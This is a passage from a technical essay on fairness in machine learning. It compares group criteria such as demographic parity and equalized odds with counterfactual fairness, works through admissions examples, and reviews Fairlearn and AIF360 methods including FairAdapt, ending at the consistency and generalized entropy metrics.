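|---|---|---|
| Above 0.110 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.104 to 0.110 | 37% | 100% |
| 0.099 to 0.104 | 37% | under 1% |
| 0.096 to 0.099 | 37% | 0% |
| Below 0.096 | 0% | 0% |

A man with a score of 0.107 is certain to get an offer, while a woman with the same score has about a one in three chance. At a score of 0.100, a woman has the better chance.

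Equalized odds is harder to achieve, because the groups have to match on both rates and therefore share a single point on the graph. Where their curves cross, a different fixed cut-off for each group is enough. If one curve lies entirely above the other, the algorithm has to make its predictions for the better-predicted group worse. It does this by ignoring the score of some people in that group and tossing a biased coin instead. The chance of a positive prediction becomes

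p × c + (1 − p) × (chance according to the cut-offs)

where p is the probability of ignoring the score and c is the bias of the coin. In Fairlearn's example with ethnic groups, the model's curve is highest for Asian patients, and for them p is 0.445 and c is 0.511. Even an Asian patient with the lowest possible score thus has a 23 per cent chance of a positive prediction, and one with the highest possible score has only a 78 per cent chance. Patients in the group labelled "Other", for whom p is zero, are certain of a positive prediction if their score is high enough. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects to this feature of the method: when groups have different mixing probabilities, nobody in one group can get the odds on offer to members of another.

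Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in the loss of accuracy. Under equalized odds, performance for everyone depends on the group the model predicts worst, so an organization that wants better predictions has to improve them for that group, perhaps by collecting better data. Fairlearn's maintainers call the immediate effect "leveling down", because the better-off group loses accuracy and the worse-off group gains nothing in absolute terms. Both descriptions are correct, but predictions for the worse-off group improve only if the organization responds to the incentive.

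### AIF360's post-processors

Bellamy and colleagues list three algorithms that change a finished model's predictions. One of them, equalized odds post-processing, also comes from Hardt and colleagues, but it needs only yes-or-no predictions. It solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, to find four probabilities. For each group, these are the chance of admitting someone the model would admit and the chance of admitting someone the model would refuse.

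Suppose the model has a false positive rate of 20 per cent in both groups, but a true positive rate of 80 per cent in group 0 and 60 per cent in group 1. If half the applicants in each group would do well and all mistakes count equally, the best solution leaves the decisions for group 1 unchanged. In group 0, it keeps a random 73 per cent of the admissions and turns a random 7 per cent of the refusals into admissions. The false positive rate stays at 20 per cent, since 0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.07 ≈ 0.2, and the true positive rate falls to 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.07 ≈ 0.6. Equalized odds now holds, but no applicant in group 1 has a better chance of admission than before.

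Calibrated equalized odds post-processing starts from calibrated scores, meaning that about 70 per cent of people with a score of 0.7 have a favourable outcome. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof that scores calibrated within each group generally cannot also satisfy equalized odds, so this algorithm can usually only move towards that criterion.

Reject option classification changes only decisions on scores within a band around the cut-off. In that band, everyone in the unprivileged group gets the favourable decision and everyone in the privileged group gets the unfavourable one. With a cut-off of 0.5 and a band from 0.45 to 0.55, an unprivileged applicant with a score of 0.46 is accepted and a privileged applicant with 0.54 is rejected. This has the same effect as setting the cut-off at 0.45 for the unprivileged group and 0.55 for the privileged group, with no randomness. The example in AIF360's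 guide tunes the algorithm to the ratio between the groups' acceptance rates, so its target is demographic parity.

AIF360's newer, scikit-learn-style interface has only the calibrated and reject option algorithms. According to Delaney and colleagues, AIF360's methods for setting separate thresholds handle only two groups, while Fairlearn's method can handle more.

All these post-processors require each person's group at the time of decision, which can rule them out. A lender may not be allowed to ask for an applicant's ethnicity, or applicants may decline to give it. In their own toolkit, Delaney and colleagues avoid this requirement by training a second model to guess the group. Even when the group is known, according to Fairlearn, someone might argue that separate cut-offs are disparate treatment under American law or direct discrimination under European law. Reweighing and ExponentiatedGradient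 use group membership in training but don't apply an explicit rule for each group when decisions are made.

### Other mitigation algorithms

The next table covers most of the other algorithms for group fairness. AIF360 also has a causal method, FairAdapt, and two algorithms for individual fairness, SenSeI and SenSR.

| Algorithm | Package | What it does | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Both | Trains a predictor against a second model that tries to infer the sensitive attribute | Demographic parity or equalized odds in Fairlearn |
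| Learned fair representations | Both | Replaces each person's features with a new description that hides the sensitive attribute | Demographic parity, balanced against accuracy |
| CorrelationRemover | Fairlearn | Removes linear correlation between the features and the sensitive attribute | No fairness criterion for predictions |
| Optimized pre-processing | AIF360 | Edits features and labels at random, with limits on how much any person's data may change | Group fairness in the edited data |
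| Disparate impact remover | AIF360 | Edits feature values but keeps the rank order within each group | Similar acceptance rates |
| Prejudice remover | AIF360 | Adds a penalty for discrimination to the training objective | Weaker link between predictions and group |

Adversarial training fits two models at the same time. The predictor is trained to predict the outcome accurately, and the adversary is trained to identify each person's group from the predictions. The predictor is penalized whenever the adversary succeeds. If the predictions end up containing no information about group, demographic parity holds. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the predictions can contain information about group as long as the outcome already reveals it. Unlike ThresholdOptimizer, this procedure does not set the rates directly, and a weak adversary may fail to detect a remaining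 disparity.

CorrelationRemover fits a linear regression that predicts each feature from the sensitive attribute, then keeps only the part of the feature that the regression does not explain. With two groups, this shifts the exam scores in each group until the averages are equal. A setting called alpha lets the developer remove only part of the correlation. Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* cautions that non-linear relationships may remain. Suppose everyone in group 0 scores 70, while half of group 1 scores 50 and the other half 90. The averages are already equal, so CorrelationRemover changes nothing, yet a cut-off of 80 would admit nobody from group 0 and half of group 1.

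Learned representations describe each person by how close they are to a few "prototypes", artificial profiles that the algorithm creates during training. Fairlearn's version, PrototypeRepresentationLearner, minimizes a weighted sum of three terms: how badly the new description reproduces the original features, how badly it predicts the label, and an approximation of the demographic parity gap. Each weight is 1 by default. A developer can raise the weight on the third term but cannot set a maximum gap. According to Fairlearn, the algorithm still runs if the developer doesn't supply the sensitive attribute, but without the third term. Zemel, Wu and colleagues designed the original method, described in *Learning Fair Representations*, to achieve individual fairness as well.

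### Averages over a fixed population

The algorithms for group fairness use very different methods, but all of them target group averages, and any guarantees they have cover only those averages. In the example with two rules, the university admits 43 per cent of each group, so demographic parity holds exactly, but every applicant's chance still depends on their group. An applicant who would do well is certain to be admitted if they are in group 1 but has only a 71 per cent chance if they are in group 0. For an applicant who would not do well, the chance is 29 per cent in group 1 and zero in group 0.

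Equal opportunity also constrains an average, but only over people with a favourable outcome. Under the thresholds for the diabetes patients, someone with a score of 0.09 who later returns to hospital has no chance of follow-up care. The criterion only requires that, among those who return, women and men go without this care at the same rate.

According to Fairlearn, its algorithms can return different predictions for identical data when they produce a randomized classifier, so a woman with a risk score of 0.100 might be offered care on one run and not on the next. Developers can access the underlying probabilities, which a hospital could use to tell her what her chance of an offer had been.

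The averages are also specific to one population. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee extends to new people only if they come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the university keeps its two rules and the same 5/7 and 2/7 probabilities, but better schooling raises the number of people in group 1 who would do well from 10 in 50 to 20 in 50. The university would admit all 20 and, on average, 2/7 of the other 30. Group 1's admission rate would rise to 57 per cent while group 0's stayed at 43 per cent, and the university would have to measure the gap and run the algorithm again to restore parity.

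## Why equal group rates do not establish counterfactual fairness

A smaller version of the earlier exam example shows how group criteria and counterfactual fairness come apart. Each applicant has an unobserved background factor U, such as aptitude, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chance in both groups. The university admits people by their test score X, which is

X = U + A

where A is again the applicant's group, 0 or 1. An applicant is qualified if X is at least 3.

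| U | Score in group 0 | Score in group 1 | Group 0, cutoff 3 | Group 1, cutoff 3 | Group 1, cutoff 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Refuse | Admit | Refuse |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | Admit | Admit | Admit |

With a cutoff of 3 for everyone, the university admits all the qualified applicants and nobody else. The true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups, so equal opportunity and equalized odds both hold. But the university admits 1/2 of group 0 and 3/4 of group 1, and the decision for people with U = 2 depends on their group.

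If the cutoff is 3 for group 0 and 4 for group 1, the university admits exactly the people with a U of 3 or 4, whichever group they are in, so the rule is counterfactually fair. Demographic parity also holds, at 1/2. But equal opportunity now fails, because the university turns away qualified applicants in group 1 who score 3, which lowers that group's true positive rate to 2/3.

The criteria give different results for people with U = 2, who are qualified in group 1 but not in group 0. Equal opportunity takes the label "qualified" as given. Kusner and colleagues argue that if the sensitive attribute is a cause of the outcome, even a perfect prediction of it is an unfair basis for a decision.

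Here too, the counterfactually fair rule has to use the applicant's group, while the unfair one ignores it. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression that predicts accidents from colour alone is not counterfactually fair, but one that uses both colour and race is, because it subtracts the part of the colour preference that comes from race.

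### The same data from a different cause

Now suppose the score is still U in group 0 but 6 − U in group 1. The background factor might be assertiveness, if teachers reward it in one group and penalize it in the other.

| U | Score in group 0 | Score in group 1 | Group 0, cutoff 3 | Group 1, cutoff 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | Refuse | Admit |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Refuse | Admit |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Admit | Refuse |
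| 4 | 4 | 2 | Admit | Refuse |

The scores in group 1 are still 2, 3, 4 and 5 in equal numbers, so the university's records look the same as before. With cutoffs of 3 and 4, it still admits half of each group, so demographic parity holds. But every person would have received the opposite decision if they had been in the other group.

Any metric that uses only labels, predictions and groups has the same value in both cases, although the rule is counterfactually fair to everyone in the first and to no one in the second. Such a metric therefore cannot verify counterfactual fairness. Adding the scores would not help, because they also match. Experimental data would not help either, because each person would still have a score in only one group.

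Meeting several group criteria at once does not establish counterfactual fairness either. With cutoffs of 2 and 3, the university admits 3/4 of each group and every qualified applicant, so demographic parity and equal opportunity both hold. This rule is counterfactually fair if the score is U + A, but if the score in group 1 is 6 − U, changing a person's group reverses the decision for everyone with a U of 1 or 4, half of the population.

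Kusner and colleagues raised this problem when they rejected a weaker causal criterion, which requires only that a change of group have no effect on the average decision. They pointed out that a rule could meet this criterion while strongly favouring half the population and strongly disfavouring the other half.

The data can limit how unfair a rule could be. There are 24 ways to pair the four scores in group 0 with the four in group 1, and all fit the records. Under cutoffs of 3 and 4, switching people's group would change nobody's decision in four of these pairings, half the population's in 16, and everyone's in four. The share of people whose decision depends on their group could therefore range from 0 to 100 per cent. For the single cutoff of 3, the range is 25 to 75 per cent, and the lower limit equals the gap between the groups' admission rates, 3/4 − 1/2.

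Researchers call this kind of calculation partial identification. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) develops an algorithm that computes such bounds for counterfactual fairness measures. According to the paper, data usually cannot determine counterfactual probabilities even when the true causal diagram is known, and the bounds should widen as the analyst assumes less.

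### Assumptions that would settle the question

To get a single answer instead of a range, the university needs two kinds of assumption. The first is a causal graph, which in this example has arrows to the score from group and from the background factor, and no link between those two. With this graph, the university can treat the distribution of scores in group 1 as the one group 0 would have had if its members had been in group 1. A gap in admission rates then proves that the rule is unfair to at least one person. But the graph is the same for X = U + A and for the reversed version, so the university cannot tell from it which score in one group corresponds to which score in the other.

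The other assumption has to supply that match. It is enough to assume an additive effect, in which group membership shifts everyone's score by the same amount. The weaker assumption that people keep their rank when their group changes is also enough, because only one of the 24 pairings, X = U + A, preserves order.

Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, use the order-preserving version. If a woman's education level is higher than that of 60 per cent of the women in the data, they assume that she would have been ahead of 60 per cent of the men had she been male. AIF360's FairAdapt algorithm relies on both this assumption and its causal graph. Plečko and Meinshausen say that nobody can verify the assumption by experiment. If it is wrong, their method still guarantees equality between groups, given the graph, but not for individuals. The same is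 true of the university with cutoffs of 3 and 4.

### The claim that the two criteria are basically equivalent

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that the individual guarantee adds very little to demographic parity. The first half of their argument, which is fairly uncontroversial, is that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background factors are independent of group. In the example, a rule that depends only on U admits the same share of each group because U has the same distribution in both.

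In the second half, Rosenblatt and Witter claim the converse, that any predictor satisfying demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. They declare the prediction itself to be the background factor. Because of demographic parity, this "factor" is independent of group. The modified predictor returns it, and since a change of group doesn't alter background factors, the prediction stays the same.

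For the university with cutoffs of 3 and 4, this means treating "admitted" as a fixed trait of each person. But if the score in group 1 is 6 − U, admission is not a fixed trait, because everyone admitted as a member of one group would be rejected as a member of the other.

Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, objects to this step in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He calls the error reification, which here means treating a mathematical construct as a real cause, and says that many researchers have made it, himself included.

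His counterexample uses scores that follow a bell curve in each group, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predictor is the number of standard deviations by which a person is above or below their own group's average:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

This prediction has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the score a person would get in group 0 and the score the same person would get in group 1. Suppose someone in group 0 is two standard deviations above average. If ρ is 1, they would also be two above average in group 1, and the prediction would not change. If ρ is 0.5, their position in group 1 is uncertain and centred on one standard deviation above average. If ρ is −1, they would be two below average. Nobody observes both scores for the same person, so ρ cannot be estimated from data, however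 large the dataset.

Silva accepts that demographic parity can lead to counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions. For example, if the effect of group is known to be additive, so that X = U + A, an analyst who looks for a linear predictor that satisfies demographic parity will end up using X − A, which is the background factor U. The restriction to linear predictors matters, because a university that admitted the top half of group 0 and the bottom half of group 1 would also satisfy demographic parity, even though every applicant's decision would depend on their group.

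The disagreement is partly about what the theorem claims. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge other researchers' result that a predictor satisfying demographic parity can fail counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given in advance. They say their setting is different because they have only the predictor and may build a causal model of their choice. Their construction works in that setting, but it shows only that some causal model would make the predictor fair. Silva's argument is stronger, because an applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know about the process that actually produced the score.

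Rosenblatt and Witter also compared the methods of Kusner and colleagues with two simple benchmarks, which adjust predictions until their distributions match across groups. They used the same law school data as Kusner and colleagues.

| Method | Typical error | p-value for equal predictions across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with all the data | 0.881 | Below 0.001 |
| Inferred "knowledge" as background factor | 0.936 | 0.951 |
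| Additive effects of race and sex | 0.908 | Below 0.001 |
| Benchmark that assumes bell curves | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Benchmark that matches ranks | 0.921 | 0.998 |

A low p-value is evidence that the predictions differ between groups. The additive method is counterfactually fair by its own equations, yet it failed this test badly. Rosenblatt and Witter treat the failure as a weakness of the method. Silva says that such a result means little if the causal model is wrong. The experiment suggests that it was wrong, since the inferred background factors were associated with group. So a test for demographic parity can reveal a bad causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter also say that both benchmarks are more accurate than the existing methods, but in their own results the additive method has a lower error than either benchmark.

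Both positions appear in papers from 2025. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* cites Rosenblatt and Witter and treats the equivalence as established. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves a narrower claim, that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of university admissions without confounding, meaning that no hidden cause affects more than one of the variables. In that model, a statistical test that rejects demographic parity would also reject counterfactual fairness, but passing the test would not show that the decisions were counterfactually fair to individuals.

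### When group and background factors are linked

So far, group and background factor have been independent. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that this is rarely true of real data, because the people in a dataset have usually been selected in some way.

Suppose that X = U + A again, but only people who score at least 2 apply. Everyone in group 1 applies, but people in group 0 with U = 1 do not, so the applicants from group 0 have a U of 2, 3 or 4. Cutoffs of 3 for group 0 and 4 for group 1 are still counterfactually fair, since they admit exactly the people with a U of 3 or 4. But the university now admits 2/3 of the applicants from group 0 and 1/2 of those from group 1. To restore demographic parity, it would have to treat some people differently because of their group.

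Fawkes and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that group and background factors are independent in the whole population, which they consider plausible for sex at birth. Counterfactually fair predictors are then guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity among the selected people only if group and background factors remain independent after selection. An analyst who wrongly assumes that they do will build a predictor that satisfies demographic parity on the data but has no valid causal interpretation.

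The assumption that background factors are independent demonstrably fails in some datasets. One is Adult, a standard test dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, which includes only people who met certain criteria, such as working more than zero hours. A woman in the population was less than half as likely as a man to be included. For the factors to be independent, that ratio would have to hold for every combination of characteristics, so no woman's chance of inclusion could exceed about 48 per cent. But any woman in the census who met the criteria was certain to be included. Therefore, no causal model with independent background factors can give the right counterfactuals for Adult.

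Shared causes have a similar effect. Family wealth, for instance, is associated with race in America and also affects education. A person's race does not cause their parents' wealth, so a predictor can use that wealth and remain counterfactually fair, though admission rates will probably differ by race. Kusner and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds such a result unacceptable should reconsider which attributes count as sensitive. They would normally expect the causes of a sensitive attribute to count as sensitive too, such as the mother's race when race is sensitive. Fawkes and colleagues read this as a requirement. Silva replies that it was never a requirement, and that choosing which attributes to protect is a value judgement no algorithm can make.

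Fawkes and colleagues also worry about disabled applicants. Someone who does well enough to apply to law school despite a severe disability is probably exceptional, but a model that ignores selection would compare them with an average applicant without the disability. Silva answers that a counterfactually fair predictor can give disabled applicants credit for what they overcame. Suppose two applicants have the same score and only one is disabled. If the disability lowers scores, the disabled applicant would have scored higher without it, so a predictor that combines each person's actual and counterfactual scores will rank that applicant at least as high as the other. This works if the counterfactual scores are roughly right, but selection gives reason to doubt that they are.

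### Whether changing someone's race is well defined

A more basic objection is that "the same person, but of a different race" may not describe anything. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual model reduces race to its outward signs, such as skin colour. If race is instead a social category, those signs matter because of a system of meanings and practices, and one cannot change the category while keeping everything else about the person the same. Her objection does not depend on the practical impossibility of changing a person's race.

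Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the point in terms of structural causal models, which assume that one can change any one mechanism without changing the others (modularity). To draw an arrow from sex to choice of university department, a researcher must assume that sex exists separately from such choices and would keep its meaning without the link. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. Their criticism also applies to group metrics to some extent, because in their view any debate about fairness between groups must start from an account of what the groups are.

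Kusner and colleagues had already replied to an earlier form of this objection. They regard a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. Experimenters have made some of these changes. In a well-known study, they sent employers fictitious résumés under white-sounding or Black-sounding names, and the résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks.

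Such experiments change what an employer perceives, not the applicant's race. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), most of the literature on causal inference now defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. The effect of perceived race is easier to define, but it covers less. For example, a university's model may not receive an applicant's race as an input and still depend on a test score that reflects years of worse schooling.

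*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) offers a reply that accepts race as a social construct. It compares race to a colour. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, one can say it did so because the object was crimson or because the object was red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, so crimson and red do not belong in one causal model as separate causes. They can instead appear in two models at different levels of detail, with a rule for translating between them.

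Mossé and colleagues treat race as the higher level. The lower level contains what makes up a person's race, which on some accounts includes appearance, ancestry and social position. Changing a person's race means changing enough of these that the person would count as belonging to another race. The counterfactual then has a definite meaning if different ways of making the change lead to roughly the same outcome.

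This answers the claim that causal models cannot represent race. The university must still decide which changes to make, and Mossé and colleagues say that this choice requires moral judgement. Two analysts who disagree about whether schooling is part of race or an effect of it could reach different verdicts on the same admissions rule, though each would have to state the assumption.

### Consequences for admissions

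Even with an agreed causal model, counterfactual fairness can lead to strange decisions. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that saw only their race and test score. Applicants in one group had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowered both their preparation and their scores. The best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of admission, regardless of score.

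This is because, in the simulation, a person could have had any score in the other group. Suppose the highest chance of admission at any score is 90 per cent, and someone in group 0 has it. Counterfactual fairness requires this person's average chance over their possible scores in group 1 to be 90 per cent as well. No score has a higher chance than that, so every score in group 1 must have a chance of exactly 90 per cent. The same reasoning in reverse gives every score in group 0 a 90 per cent chance too. If the college can admit only a quarter of applicants, the shared chance must be 25 per cent instead.

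A lottery does not even help diversity much. Nilforoshan and colleagues found another policy that would have produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group, so everyone who valued either aim would have preferred it. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, such an alternative exists for almost every possible distribution of applicants.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also describe an exception to the lottery result, though they doubt that real effects are so regular. If group membership shifts every score by the same constant, cutoffs that differ by that constant are counterfactually fair, as with the cutoffs of 3 and 4. The university can then have a useful and counterfactually fair rule, but it cannot verify that the shift is constant. If it allows for more realistic uncertainty about each person, the criterion may permit only a lottery.

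In partial defence of the criterion, Silva says that its purpose is to select which information a prediction may use, and that a university can add other goals afterwards, such as a minimum intake from some group. Such goals would help with diversity, but if a university's only data were race and a score with unpredictable effects, the criterion would still leave it with no usable information about merit.

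A more fundamental criticism, in Silva's view, is that a counterfactually fair prediction does not change the conditions an applicant will face later. With cutoffs of 2 and 3, for example, the university admits unqualified people from group 0 who score 2, and some of them may fail and lose time and money. Silva argues that institutions should share such losses through policies that a prediction model cannot supply, perhaps public funds for struggling borrowers or easier transfers between degree programmes.

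### Versions that permit some causal routes

Counterfactual fairness as first defined rules out every route by which a sensitive attribute might affect a decision, and some of those routes may be legitimate. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. This gap arose because women had applied more often to departments that were harder to get into, and it disappeared within departments.

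Someone who thinks applicants choose their department freely might accept a gap that arises this way and object only to a direct effect of sex on the decision. Path-specific fairness allows for this view by having the analyst mark certain paths in the causal graph as unfair. The decision must then stay the same when the sensitive attribute changes along those paths only.

Nilforoshan and colleagues describe a case in which race affects educational opportunities. Opportunities affect a student's preparation, and both affect the test score. An admissions committee might accept the effect that runs through preparation but reject the one that runs directly from opportunities to the score, since it may reflect access to coaching. The calculation for one applicant has four steps.

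1. Work out what opportunities the applicant would have had as a member of another race.
2. Keep the applicant's preparation as it actually is.
3. Recalculate the score from the new opportunities and the actual preparation.
4. Apply the admissions rule to the new score and the applicant's actual race.

The rule is fair in this sense if the average chance of admission for applicants with the same race and score is the same as before.

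The choice of which routes to accept can change whether a decision rule is fair. In the example with X = U + A, suppose the university objects to any direct effect of group on its decisions. If the extra point in group 1 comes from better preparation and the university accepts that route, a single cutoff of 3 is fair. If the point comes from coaching and the university rejects that route, the single cutoff is unfair and cutoffs of 3 and 4 are fair. The admission rates are the same in both cases, so the university cannot use a metric to make this choice either. Plečko and Meinshausen point out that the choice may depend on the purpose of the decision, since an employer might accept differences in physical strength when hiring for a manual job, while an athletics programme recruiting students might not.

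Path-specific fairness does not remove the earlier difficulties. In the admissions simulation, the best policy under it was again a lottery. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes that the method still toggles race at the top of a causal diagram, so it shares the logic that Kohler-Hausmann criticizes. Calculating the effect along each path also usually requires independent background factors. Fawkes and colleagues note that two prominent papers on path-specific fairness ran experiments on the Adult data, where this independence fails.

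## Individual and causal methods in AIF360 and in other packages

AIF360 has had a causal method since September 2022, when version 0.5.0 added FairAdapt. According to the release notes of AIF360 (2022), the code came from Drago Plečko, who had devised the method with Nicolai Meinshausen. FairAdapt is one of 15 mitigation algorithms listed on the GitHub page of AI Fairness 360, so Zhang and colleagues reasonably write that the package does not focus on counterfactual fairness. But their description of its criteria as "association-based" leaves out FairAdapt and several tools for individual fairness.

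Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen (2024) also overlook it in *fairadapt*, where they call their original R package the only "causally aware" software in a comparison that includes AIF360.

### How FairAdapt changes the data

FairAdapt changes the data before anyone trains a model. The user supplies a causal graph, and one group serves as the reference. For each person in the other group, the algorithm estimates the values they would have had as a member of the reference group and replaces the real values with these estimates.

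Suppose a university believes that group affects both school grades and test scores, and that grades also affect test scores. Group 0 is the reference group. An applicant from group 1 has a grade of 60 and a test score of 52.

1. Start with grades, which depend only on group. In group 1 they are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, in equal numbers, and in group 0 they are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The applicant is in the middle of group 1, so the grade becomes the middle one in group 0, which is 70.
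2. Move on to the test. Members of group 1 with a grade of 60 score 44, 48 or 52, so the applicant is at the top. Members of group 0 with a grade of 70 score 60, 65 or 75, so the test score becomes 75.
3. In the training data, adapt the label as well. Suppose that 40 per cent of people with this applicant's original values did well, against 60 per cent of people in group 0 with the adapted values. FairAdapt keeps the favourable labels and turns a random third of the unfavourable ones into favourable ones, which brings the rate up to 60 per cent.

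In symbols, with E for the grade, T for the test score and a star for adapted values, the first two steps solve

P(E ≥ e | A = 1) = P(E ≥ e* | A = 0)

P(T ≥ t | E = e, A = 1) = P(T ≥ t* | E = e*, A = 0)

The order matters because the second equation uses the result of the first. Real datasets rarely contain many people with exactly the same grade, so the R package estimates these distributions, by default with a random forest.

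The university can then train any model on the adapted data. When someone from group 1 applies, the university has to adapt their values too, so it needs to know the applicant's group when it makes the decision.

Plečko and colleagues call the adapted record a person's "fair twin". They tried the method on data about US government employees from a 2018 census survey. Women were the reference group, so their salaries stayed the same. The method estimated that a 64-year-old man who earned about $43,000 would have earned about $36,200 as a woman, and that a 38-year-old man who earned $99,000 would have earned $82,000. An employee or a court could inspect such a pair of records and dispute the assumptions behind them.

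### What FairAdapt guarantees

Plečko and Meinshausen prove two results about any model trained on and applied to adapted data. If the causal graph is right, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so they satisfy demographic parity. If people also keep their rank when their group changes, each person's prediction would be the same in either group, which is a strong form of counterfactual fairness.

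In the earlier example with scores of 1 to 4 in group 0 and 2 to 5 in group 1, FairAdapt would lower every score in group 1 by one point to match the score of the same rank in group 0. A cutoff of 3 on the adapted scores then gives the same decisions as separate cutoffs of 3 for group 0 and 4 for group 1. These decisions are counterfactually fair to everyone if X = U + A, but to no one if the score in group 1 is 6 − U.

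Both results depend on the graph. If the user leaves out the arrow from group to grades, FairAdapt does not adjust the grades, and admission rates may still differ. The original proof also assumes that nothing in the data causes the sensitive attribute and that no hidden cause affects two variables. Plečko and colleagues have since relaxed both conditions in the R package, but they warn that selection into the dataset could still invalidate the conclusions.

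The proofs also don't account for estimation error. In a simulated admissions dataset, with 500 students for training, adaptation reduced the gap between men's and women's average final scores from 0.70 to 0.07.

Some randomness is also unavoidable. If a variable has only a few possible values, many people share the same one and have no exact rank, so FairAdapt breaks the ties at random, as it did with the labels in step 3. Two runs can therefore give the same person different predictions. Averaging over many runs would make the predictions more stable, but Plečko and colleagues advise against it because the average may no longer meet the fairness criterion.

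### Limits of the AIF360 version

AIF360's version of FairAdapt depends on R. Depscope, a site that tracks software dependencies, lists rpy2, a library for running R code from Python, as a requirement for the algorithm. A team that works only in Python would therefore have to maintain a second language just to use it.

According to AIF360's documentation, the user sets only the name of the sensitive attribute, which must have two values, and an adjacency matrix. Each 1 in this grid stands for an arrow from the row's variable to the column's. The manual for the R version of Plečko and Meinshausen's method describes several more options.

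| Feature | R package | AIF360 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit some causal routes | Yes | No |
| Allow for hidden causes shared by two variables | Yes | No |
| Give the order of the variables instead of a full graph | Yes | No |
| Choose how to estimate the distributions | Yes | No |
| Adapt new people's data in a separate step | Yes | No |
| Sensitive attribute with more than two values | No | No |

The first row matters most for fairness. In the R package, a user can name "resolving variables", which the algorithm leaves unchanged because group membership may legitimately affect them. At Berkeley, the choice of department could be one. When Plečko and colleagues made the test score a resolving variable in their simulated data, the remaining gap in final scores was 0.30 instead of 0.07.

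AIF360 has no such option. A user could probably get the same effect by deleting every arrow that leads from group to the test score, directly or through other variables, because FairAdapt changes only the variables that group affects. But the graph would then show incorrectly how the scores arose, and later readers would need to know why.

Plečko and Meinshausen describe a case that shows why the algorithm adapts labels. In this case, a resolving variable differs between groups but has no effect on the outcome. If the labels still contain the effect of group, the model can use the resolving variable as a stand-in for group and favour the same people as before.

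AIF360's FairAdapt adapts training and test data together in a single call. Plečko and colleagues recommend adapting them separately for most uses, and jointly mainly when the training set is small. In R, the joint version pools both sets to estimate the distributions, so an applicant's adapted score can depend on who else is in the batch. A university using AIF360 would have to rerun the whole procedure for one late application. According to AIF360's documentation, FairAdapt also breaks scikit-learn's conventions, which can make it difficult to use in a standard pipeline.

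FairAdapt takes a single table with one row per person. For a programme like PowerED, a developer could give each week its own columns and draw arrows between them in the causal graph, but FairAdapt would return adapted records and no rule for choosing the next treatment. It would also adapt past treatments, which the sequential definition of counterfactual fairness keeps fixed. PyCFRL was designed for sequences of decisions like these.

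### Consistency and generalized entropy

AIF360's other individual tools need no causal graph. The consistency score compares each person's decision with the decisions for the people most like them:

consistency = 1 − average of |Ŷ − average Ŷ among the nearest neighbours|

If the university admits an applicant but only three of the five applicants most similar to them, the difference is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A score of 1 means that the university treats every applicant like their neighbours, so a university that refused everybody would also score 1.

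Consistency can favour a counterfactually unfair rule. If X = U + A, as before, and similarity depends only on the test score, a single cutoff of 3 gives people with equal scores equal decisions, so consistency is 1. The counterfactually fair rule sets the cutoff at 3 for group 0 and 4 for group 1, so the university admits people from group 0 who score 3 and refuses people from group 1 with the same score. Together, these two sets make up a quarter of all applicants, and if their neighbours are an even mix of both groups, consistency falls to 0.875.

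Generalized entropy comes from economists' measures of income inequality. For predictions, each person's "benefit" b is Ŷ − Y + 1, which is 0 for someone wrongly refused, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for someone wrongly admitted. In the most common version, the index for n people with an average benefit of μ is

(1 / 2n) × sum of [(b / μ)² − 1]

In the earlier example, the university wrongly refused two of the ten applicants and wrongly admitted one, so the average benefit is 0.9 and the index is about 0.18. AIF360 can also calculate how much of this inequality is between groups. Women's average benefit is 0.8 and men's is 1, and that difference accounts for only about 0.006 of the 0.18. Nearly all the inequality is therefore among people of the same sex, and a comparison of group averages would not show it.

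The index does not depend on whether two people are similar, so it doesn't test individual fairness in Dwork and colleagues' sense. It also doesn't measure accuracy, because it would be zero if the university admitted ten people who would all do badly.

### Training for similar treatment

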